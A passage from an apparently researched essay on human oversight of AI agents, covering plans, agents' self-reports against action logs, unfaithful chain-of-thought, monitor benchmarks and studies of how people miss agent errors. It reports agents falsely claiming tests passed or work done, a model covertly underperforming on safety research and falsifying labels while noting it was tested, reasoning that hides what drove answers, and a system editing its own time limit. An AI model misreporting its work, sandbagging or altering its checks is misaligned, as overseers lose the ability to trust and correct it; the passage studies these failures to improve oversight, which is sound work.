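But a shared plan is also an agreement. Someone who accepts a plan to buy a charger from Microsoft's site has not agreed to buy one anywhere else. Suchman's argument is about how people come to act as they do, and it does not address what one party may hold another to. An agent can treat most of a plan as a resource and some of it as binding.

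### How much detail to include

A more detailed plan is more binding but harder to read. Magentic-UI writes its plans in ordinary sentences so that users can understand them, rather than as computer programs, which would allow more complicated plans. Even so, five of the 12 study participants found the plans wordy or complained that single steps combined several ideas.

A rough calculation can show how long a plan is worth reading. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a plan contains a serious misunderstanding, and that catching it would save two hours. A reader who catches half of such mistakes saves 6 minutes on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 120), so the plan is worth reading if it takes less time than that. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants who could not edit plans distrusted the flawed ones only about one time in eight. At that rate, reading saves 1.5 minutes on average. Extra detail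 is worthwhile only if it helps the reader catch more mistakes, but a longer read is justified if a mistake could waste much more than two hours.

A step therefore needs more detail if the agent could follow it exactly and still produce something the person would reject. For example, a plan for the fly task would have needed to mention the average for each fly, but not the output file's format if any format would do. An agent could help people spot such gaps by stating its assumptions, as the Excel prototype does when a user skips a question.

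The right length for a plan also depends on how much can be known at the start. Some of Cocoa's users wanted to plan brainstorming one step at a time, because each step depended on the results of the previous one. Another participant suggested nested plans for long jobs with many known parts, with short steps that open to show more detail.

### When the plan stops fitting

A plan may need to change after work starts because websites fail, products sell out, or early results change what the person wants. When Magentic-UI's orchestrator determines that a plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. Participants liked it when the system adapted to errors, but three found it excessive to approve changes they had just requested.

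An agent could avoid many of these interruptions by distinguishing the choices it can make itself from those that belong to the user. If the search box on Microsoft's site breaks, the agent can browse the list of chargers instead, since the user never cared how it found the page. If the charger is out of stock, the agent should ask before switching to Amazon, because the user chose the shop. It should also ask before making changes that would cost more or that the user could not undo. An accepted plan does not fully settle when to interrupt the user during a run, but it records some of the choices that are the user's to make.

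The agent should also keep the old plan and mark what has changed. Cocoa deletes the steps it replaces, and some participants wanted them back because the results were still useful. An AMBIPOM user asked for a visual comparison after each revision, and three people who tried Magentic-UI wanted changes to be easier to see. If the agent overwrites the original plan, a user who returns after the run can compare the work only with a plan the agent may have rewritten to match what it did.

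## Whether an agent's account matches what it did

Someone who comes back after a long run often relies on the agent's self-report, which can mislead in three ways. It can omit something important. A true but general summary of the fruit-fly task, for example, would have omitted that the agent used only one fly. It can include a false claim, such as that the agent averaged each fly's speeds first. Or it can include reasons that did not produce the behaviour, which researchers call an unfaithful explanation. For example, the agent might have said it chose its fly because that fly was typical, when the real reason was that it had the most heavily labelled track.

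An action log can expose omissions and false statements, but not an unfaithful explanation, because it records what an agent did and not why.

### What self-reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' self-reports with action logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers used the agents on their own projects. Claude Code was used in 83 per cent of the sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls in total.

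A small language model split each self-report into separate claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one logged action, using simple rules where a claim named a file or command and the language model for most of the rest. They defined omission as

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim ÷ all logged actions)

Omission averaged 0.906, so a typical self-report mentioned about one action in eleven.

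They also gave the language model only the self-report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. The score for each list was

2 × (listed actions that match the log) ÷ (actions listed + actions logged)

This score averaged 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log.

Both results mostly reflect how short the self-reports were. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report four claims. If each claim can match only one action, four claims leave at least 55 of 59 actions unmatched, an omission rate of 0.93. A claim such as "updated every file that calls this function" counts as one action even if it covers a dozen edits. A reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions would score only 0.13. The study shows that users get a very brief account, but it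 doesn't show that the agents chose the wrong things to include.

In the paper's analysis, the omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is statistically significant but far too small to be a useful sign that a run has gone wrong. According to the abstract, however, omission did not depend on whether a person later had to correct the work.

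### When an omission is a fault

A summary has to leave some actions out, because one that listed all 59 would be as long as the log. If an agent reads many files and overwrites a colleague's work, a self-report that mentions five of the file reads has an omission of 0.92, and one that mentions only the overwriting has an omission of 0.98. The second is much more useful despite its higher omission. Only 0.3 per cent of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, so a self-report could leave them all out with almost no effect on its score.

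An omission is a fault if the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next. The biologists did not need to know which files the agent had opened, but they would have rejected the result if they had known about the single fly. Some such facts do not correspond to any particular action. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without saying so.

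*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model monitor, which reviews software work for the user, can find consequential choices that nobody has pointed out. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 cases. The monitor has to identify the choices the user should check and locate the evidence for them.

In the SpecGAP set, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the specifications of software projects but kept the code that implemented them. The monitor has to find behaviour that the shortened specification no longer determines. One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of models.

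SilentSwap changes each project's code in five places but leaves the specification the same. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches might accept answers with a similar meaning. The project's existing tests still pass after each change, but a test written for that change goes from passing to failing, which confirms that the behaviour is different.

FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Each record stops just before the user objects to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor has to identify that decision.

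Eight models acted as monitors, each working from the original material and then from an "evidence graph". To build the graph, an ordinary program groups related pieces of code or related actions and links each one to its source. The table gives the models' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other language models judged whether the monitors had identified the right choices, and fixed rules were used to score the evidence.

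| Set | Identifying the choice: original material | Identifying the choice: evidence graph | Locating the evidence: original material | Locating the evidence: evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Individual models' scores varied widely around the averages. In SilentSwap, Kimi K3 scored 0.69 for understanding what had changed when working from the original material, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.13. The graph helped monitors in SilentSwap find the changed code much more than it helped them understand the change, so a monitor may point a user to the right lines but describe them wrongly.

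The monitor did worse on longer records. Across three of the models, it cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of FeedbackTrace cases for the shortest third of the records, but in 42 per cent for the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

Only FeedbackTrace tests monitors on choices that agents made while working, because the researchers created the gaps and changes in the other two sets. But FeedbackTrace has only one right answer per session, the decision that the user objected to, so a monitor that raised a different and equally serious problem would score badly. The eight models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 but not the strongest models now available, which may do better.

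### Drift towards the plan

An agent that has departed from its plan may still describe its work as if it had followed the plan. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan *P*, the log *L* and the self-report *R* into sequences of action types. They compared the sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with or without other steps in between. Divergence is the share of the plan that is missing from the log by this measure:

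divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) ÷ length of *P*

Repair measures whether the self-report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) ÷ length of *R* − LCS(*R*, *L*) ÷ length of *R*

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If the self-report lists reading, editing and testing, all three steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so repair is also 0.33. If it lists only reading and editing, both steps are in the plan and the log, so repair is 0.

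Divergence averaged 0.36 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log. Divergence did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code, so leaving the plan was not in itself a sign of bad work. Among the 2,327 of these sessions that also had a usable self-report, repair was positive in 39 per cent, and the median repair was zero.

However, repair rose with divergence (the correlation was 0.55). Self-reports tended to fit the log better than the plan when agents followed their plans exactly, but the plan better than the log when agents departed furthest from their plans. The relationship hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three sequences.

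If this is right, self-reports are least reliable about the steps that would most surprise the user. But the way the researchers coded the actions could have produced some of the pattern. They assigned action types based on wording in the plans and self-reports, but based on tool names and commands in the log. If "check the tests" counted as reading in the text and as running a command in the log, the plan would seem to differ from the log and the self-report would seem to match the plan, even if the agent had done exactly what it said. The researchers hand-checked the two steps that relied on a language model, but not the assignment of action types.

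One of those steps, picking out planned actions from the agents' prose, passed its check, but the other failed. Of the 171 actions the model extracted, 138 were in the text, and overall accuracy exceeded a threshold set in advance.

### Claims without evidence

The step needed to count false claims failed. In that step, the language model judged whether actions in the log supported the claims that simple rules could not match. The researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model on 56 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185.

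The model accepted too many of the agents' claims, 67 per cent compared with 36 per cent in the hand coding. The study therefore cannot show how common false claims are or when agents make them. The model's overall figure, 35.3 per cent of claims unsupported, is not a usable estimate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich regard it as a lower bound, but an unsupported claim can still be true. For example, an agent may have fixed a bug without checking the fix.

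One agent reported that all tests passed, but according to its log, it had only searched through the test files and had not run any tests. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but had only inspected an earlier automated check and read some files. Both agents claimed a finished result without taking the action that would have produced or confirmed it.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 23 per cent of the 16,118 episodes found, the agent had misreported the state of its work, usually by claiming success too early. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections became less frequent overall, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The method misses every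 false claim that the developer did not notice or did not mention.

Newer models seem to make fewer false claims about their work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks selected to provoke false reports. When a search tool was missing, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons used the highest reasoning setting, and the card does not present them as rates in ordinary use.

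In a simulated research task for the same card, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo cautioned that such low rates are weak evidence, because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections, so asking an agent whether its report is accurate is a weak check.

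### Reasons that did not drive the behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this reasoning can be an unfaithful record of why a model did something. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words.

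Each problem needs its own test. Researchers detect justifications written after the fact by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They find out whether the written steps matter by altering or removing some of them and seeing whether performance drops. They look for hidden content by rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance then drops, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

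In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but the result shows that sensible-looking reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

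In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured something easier by having a language model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility, in their narrower sense, is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They included only correct answers to hard problems, because a model is more likely to need written reasoning to solve those.

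To check the ratings, the researchers deliberately damaged good reasoning. Encoding the text or translating it into an invented language sharply lowered its legibility score, and removing important steps lowered its coverage score. They then rated five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Legibility scores ranged from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum, and coverage scores from 95% to 99%.

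These high scores are compatible with Anthropic's low ones, because a model can copy an answer from a hint and then write a clear and complete derivation that would score well on both scales. Emmons and colleagues say their measure does not test faithfulness. They think nobody can measure faithfulness directly without a much better understanding of a model's internal computation.

Results from 2026 suggest that written reasoning is becoming less informative in some leading models. OpenAI tested whether a second model could infer facts about Astra's behaviour from its reasoning, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra. This was harder than with Sol's reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length.

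The gap remained in two of the tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a user could have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning behind it.

The trend differs between companies. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still readable and informative. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, and none of the three publishes results for all the main kinds of unfaithfulness.

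Many users cannot read the full reasoning. Only 670 of the 5,851 coding sessions included any, and the median passage was 40 characters long, which suggests it was a summary. Users can still treat a stated reason as a guess and test it. If the agent says it chose a fly for being typical, the biologists could give a different typical fly the most heavily labelled track and run the task again. If the agent switches to that fly, its explanation was wrong.

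### Making an account easier to check

One remedy is to link every claim in a self-report to the logged actions behind it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. The system records messages, commands and results while the agent works, and a language model then groups the records and links them. A reader can start from a conclusion, follow the links to the files and checks that support it, and open the original records.

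In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and tested it. The agent then noticed that the function did not handle missing locations, fixed this and ran another test. In its final message, the agent reported a single passing run, but the linked records showed which test covered which behaviour.

LEDGER's weak point is that it relies on a language model to link each claim to the records that support it. A similar step failed in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study. If the model accepts weak evidence, it could give a false claim a convincing link. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and describe the links as an aid rather than a source of truth. They illustrate the system with two case studies but do not test whether it helps people find errors.

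Links also work better for actions than for results. "Edited the settings file" needs only a link to the edit, but "all tests pass" needs a link to a test run that finished after the last relevant change. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any claimed result that no logged action confirms. This would have caught the agent that only searched the test files. It would not have caught the fly substitution, because the claim to have calculated average speeds would have linked to code that did run.

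Links are only as reliable as the log they point to, so the agent should not write the log or be able to change it. The Sakana AI system that tried to edit its own time limit shows why an agent should not have the ability to change its log. The recording software must also show where the log has gaps. LEDGER copies the whole session transcript because its live recording can miss some tool calls, and it lists any entries it cannot interpret.

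Another remedy is to make the agent report its assumptions and its departures from the plan. Sun and colleagues added reviews to the coding agent Codex that look for choices the user left open, changes of approach that need approval or disclosure, and conclusions that the evidence does not support. In tests on five research tasks based on known problems, Codex disclosed the main problem in all five with the reviews and in none without them. In one task, some of a model's test data had leaked into its training, so an apparent improvement was not real. In another, a check of an online service had passed using saved responses, without contacting the service.

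The five cases show that an agent can disclose more when something directs it to look, but five selected cases are not enough to estimate how often the reviews would miss a problem or raise a trivial one. A general instruction to list assumptions may achieve less, because an agent can list only the ones it has noticed. The software could instead have filled in a required field with the number of flies behind each average, counted from the data actually used. That field would have shown 1 whatever the agent believed.

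## How well people find an agent's errors

A field showing that every average comes from a single fly helps only if someone reads it and notices the problem. In three sets of experiments published in 2026, people reviewing an agent's work missed about half or more of its errors, and they often felt confident about the result.

### More than anyone will read

One difficulty is the amount of material to read. Magentic-One's agents exchanged 7,230 words about presidents' birthplaces, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, probably longer than looking up the answer. The length comes partly from the design described in *Magentic-One* (2024), in which a lead agent plans the work, keeps two running ledgers, assigns tasks to the other agents and retries after errors, so a single step can produce several messages.

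Interfaces usually condense such a log into a trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors using a trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, whose trace shows the planned steps, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

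In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

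Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some did not follow up on their suspicions. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation design was a short written justification with phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. It did not show the order of events.

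Participants judged finished answers with each design and could still open the full trace.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The gap between 39 and 65 per cent is only six judgements, 9 of 23 against 15 of 23. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so the Flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The reasons participants gave are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

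A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers usually come from one too. If 95 per cent of an agent's right answers and 85 per cent of its wrong ones come from a sensible-looking process, seeing one should barely raise the reader's confidence in the answer. A reader who checked only the general process would have missed the fly substitution too.

Still, participants struggled when a display left out the agent's process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation design. Participants who were asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked the full trace first on average, although it was the least liked overall.

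### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary), with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The difference is 41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62, so *g* is −0.65 after the correction. Across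 all answers, participants were only 12 seconds faster on average with the new interface (*g* = −0.29).

With the new interface, accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent (*g* = 0.18), or two more correct judgements out of 48. It helped participants find errors sooner, but the paper's averages imply that it didn't help them find more. Participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the improvement came from accepting two more of the right ones.

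The new interface also made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in those answers rose from 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85). Their average confidence in the right answers they accepted was 5.0 with the ordinary trace and 4.7 with the new interface, so they no longer felt less sure of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

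The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A checklist based on independent evidence might have had a different effect, but the researchers did not test one.

The samples were small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made people moderately worse or much better at judging answers. The interval for the time taken to find an error extends slightly past zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors starts at 0.01, and that result is based on 22 judgements. Many participants also chose to open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. The study is good evidence that people miss errors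 with both interfaces, but it leaves open whether the new one changes how many they miss.

### Checks that could not have found the error

A larger experiment shows where people's checks go wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's programs were correct. Two had "blatant" defects, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had "silent" defects and passed the tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

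People readily noticed the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. Two more people fixed the defect by other routes, one by reading the code.

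One program was supposed to total a gym member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Entering a charge of 20 and a refund of 20 would reveal it, because the program would report 20 instead of zero.

The researchers also looked for outward signs of effective oversight. Eye movements, tracked with smart glasses, gave mixed results. People who fixed a silent defect shifted their gaze less often than those who missed it, averaging 147 fixations a minute against 167, but the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other had a higher fixation rate on the one they fixed. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures. People did spend longer on the defects they fixed than on those they missed, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and spent more of that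 time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Rating reviewers by how much they click and type would therefore overlook some of the best checking.

On a five-point scale, the same 16 people rated their own thoroughness almost one point higher for the defect they fixed. Asking reviewers whether they checked more carefully than usual may therefore be more useful than asking how confident they are.

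Skill in Python also helped. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### When the evidence contradicts the text

Readers can find some errors only by comparing two parts of the work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants worked with a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset did not record who had left, a fact given in the instructions, so participants had to construct a stand-in for that information.

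The agent's usual solution contained a serious mistake called label leakage. Suppose it marks everyone who does more than ten hours of after-hours work a week as likely to leave, then trains a model to predict those marks from data that includes after-hours work. The model will learn the ten-hour rule and score above 90 per cent without learning anything about who really leaves. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with leakage, and none of the 11 noticed. Two had reviewed the work by asking agents to check it. Both submitted everything the task required, but the checks did not alert them to the leakage.

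Participants then worked without AI on a related analysis of who used Microsoft's Copilot and how that use related to their working patterns. They edited a plan and critiqued a finished notebook, both containing deliberate flaws. More than half of them raised most of the flaws that the text stated outright. For instance, 70 per cent objected to removing everyone who did not use Copilot. Hardly anybody caught flaws that required comparing a claim with its evidence. The notebook reported correlations of practically zero, such as −0.005, beside a passage explaining what a negative correlation would mean. Nobody pointed out that the analysis had found no relationship.

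A reader can often judge a bad step from one sentence, but to spot the missing result, they have to read the sentence, find the number and decide whether the two match. The leakage was hard to see for the same reason. The reader had to compare the definition of the stand-in with the list of inputs, because each looked acceptable alone.

Participants with more data-science experience understood their own work better on average, scoring 51 per cent on questions about it against 22 per cent for the others, but three of the eight experts scored zero. People who stayed closely involved also understood their work better, but they completed less of it. The seven with the best understanding completed an average of 30 per cent of the required work, compared with 76 per cent for the other 11 the researchers could assess. Some might have both understood and finished the work given more than half an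 hour.

Participants who were more comfortable delegating to an agent were more confident in their results (correlation 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

### Developers' rules of thumb

Professional developers seldom review everything either. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the same company, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They relied on rules of thumb to check its work afterwards.

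Several developers treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one explained. But the plan is misleading when the agent departs from it, as agents often did in the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed. Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were complete enough. That may be true in principle, but the silent defects show that tests can miss a lot.

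Many people spot-checked the agent's output, summaries and stated reasons by eye. They tended to trust the agent on subjects that were new to them, even though they were least able to notice mistakes there. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time. But if both misread the prompt in the same way, they could agree on a wrong answer up to 10 per cent of the time.

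Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers said they had to review the code again after each fix an agent made, because the agent might have changed other parts too. They also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that colleagues depended on, while others let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The defence is reasonable, but the rules are less independent than they look, because the agent may have written the plan, the tests, the summary and the reasons. If it misunderstood the goal, all four can be consistent and still be wrong.

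### Standards that change during the task

Reviewers also have trouble because they may not have decided what counts as correct. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the aquarium charged different prices on different days. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest price, and one the weekend price. None could have specified this beforehand, because they didn't know that prices varied.

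Other participants changed their goals as results came in, adding dishes once they had seen the menu or asking for a new format. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes, which a benchmark would score as wrong, but decided that five was "probably good enough".

An agent can make an assumption without the user realising there was a choice. On the aquarium's website, buyers have to tick a box to get the price for Washington state residents, and Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. On the website of a children's museum in Seattle, which showed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family was local. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium. One noticed because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

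### Why reliable agents can be harder to oversee

A person who keeps finding good work has less and less reason to look closely. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Researchers call this complacency, and it is much older than language models. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when it fails.

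Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that people's vigilance after a blatant defect can fade very quickly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and across all tasks, people caught about 40 per cent of silent defects whether or not they had already met a blatant one. The result justifies a larger study, but it does not establish how long vigilance lasts.

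Passi and Singh conclude that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. People may still be better off with reliable agents, because fewer errors can get through overall. Suppose one agent gets 20 results in 100 wrong and its user catches half, so ten errors get through. A better agent gets two wrong and its complacent user catches one error in ten, so an average of 1.8 get through. The user is worse off with the better agent only if they give it work in which an undetected error does more than about five and a half times as much harm. That could easily happen, since people tend to save their most important work for the agents they trust.

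### Evidence that would look different if the work were wrong

People are better at finding an agent's errors when they have evidence that separates good work from bad. A failed test is the simplest such evidence, which is why the blatant defects caused so little trouble. Training an agent can also make some of its outputs easier to check, but well-chosen evidence can help users a good deal even without that training.

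Passi and Singh describe an example from another task in the fruit-fly laboratory, where an agent had to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. Before looking at the labels, the lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs over about two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The researcher could see this at a glance, without reading any code or trusting the agent's description of it.

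The plot works because the researcher has studied flies and knows what it should look like. Someone who did not know that the legs alternate would learn nothing from it. Some errors also don't show up in the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two can attach every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks right. To catch that, the researcher would need a different check, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

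The assumptions in the Specification helped in a similar way. Several participants praised them, and two used them to find errors. One participant valued the design for showing what the agent could not find, which the Flowchart and Citation designs had hidden behind apparently confident answers. For the aquarium, users who saw the line "youth price not found; estimated" would have known which number to look up. A green tick beside "compared annual and daily prices" would not have helped them, because the agent would have made that comparison whether the price was real or invented.

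People can also learn to produce better evidence themselves. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three programs had done before starting the next three. They made extra checks about as often in the second round (91 per cent of cases) as in the first (92 per cent), but they fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the gain. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had got right made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly.

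Such feedback is rare in ordinary work, where a missed error may not surface for months, if at all. An agent could provide some of it by suggesting a test that its result might fail, such as the matching charge and refund, and asking the user to predict the total before running the test.

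## Correcting and redirecting an agent at work

Finding an error is useful only if the person can then change what the agent does. Suppose a user asks an agent to move 300 old reports from a shared folder into an archive and update the index page that links to them. After 120 reports, the user notices the agent moving one that should stay, and types "not that file". The agent has to decide what to do about this report, the ones it has already moved, and the ones it hasn't moved yet.

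### Six ways to intervene

A person can change several things about a run, from a single action to the goal itself.

| Intervention | What it changes | What the agent must do with work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Whether the agent carries on | Start nothing new, bring the current step to a safe end and report where things stand |
| Undoing | The effects of earlier actions | Reverse those actions and whatever depended on them, and list what it cannot reverse |
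| Taking over | Who does the work | Stop acting and hand over a record of what is finished, half finished and not started |
| Correcting a step | One action or result | Redo the step, then every later step that used its result |
| Adding a constraint | Which actions the agent may take | Check finished work against the constraint, as well as the steps still to come |
| Changing the goal | What counts as success | Keep what serves the new goal, reverse or set aside the rest, and make a new plan |

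An agent stopped at an arbitrary moment may leave, for example, an index page pointing to reports that have moved. Some products make it hard to stop the agent at all. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that users of five could not easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the run.

Whether an agent can undo an action depends on what the action affected. An agent that has moved a report can move it back, but it can't unsend an email telling staff that the report has moved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of 695 documented incidents, concludes that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. The same model may be easy to correct in one product and very hard in another.

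Someone who takes over from an agent needs to know how far the work has got. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long the person takes to respond and then to gain competent control, how much information reaches them, whether the state of the work is preserved, and what the agent does during the delay. If the agent keeps moving reports while the user reads its handover note, the note will be out of date before the user finishes it.

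With the other three interventions, the agent stays in charge, so it has to reconcile its earlier work with the new instruction. If the user adds "keep anything from the legal team", the agent must check the 120 reports it has already moved as well as the remaining 180.

### Updates in the middle of a task

Agents often fail at this reconciliation. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents on it with 165 web tasks. They rewrote each request to be incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, then sent the matching addition, revision or retraction partway through the run.

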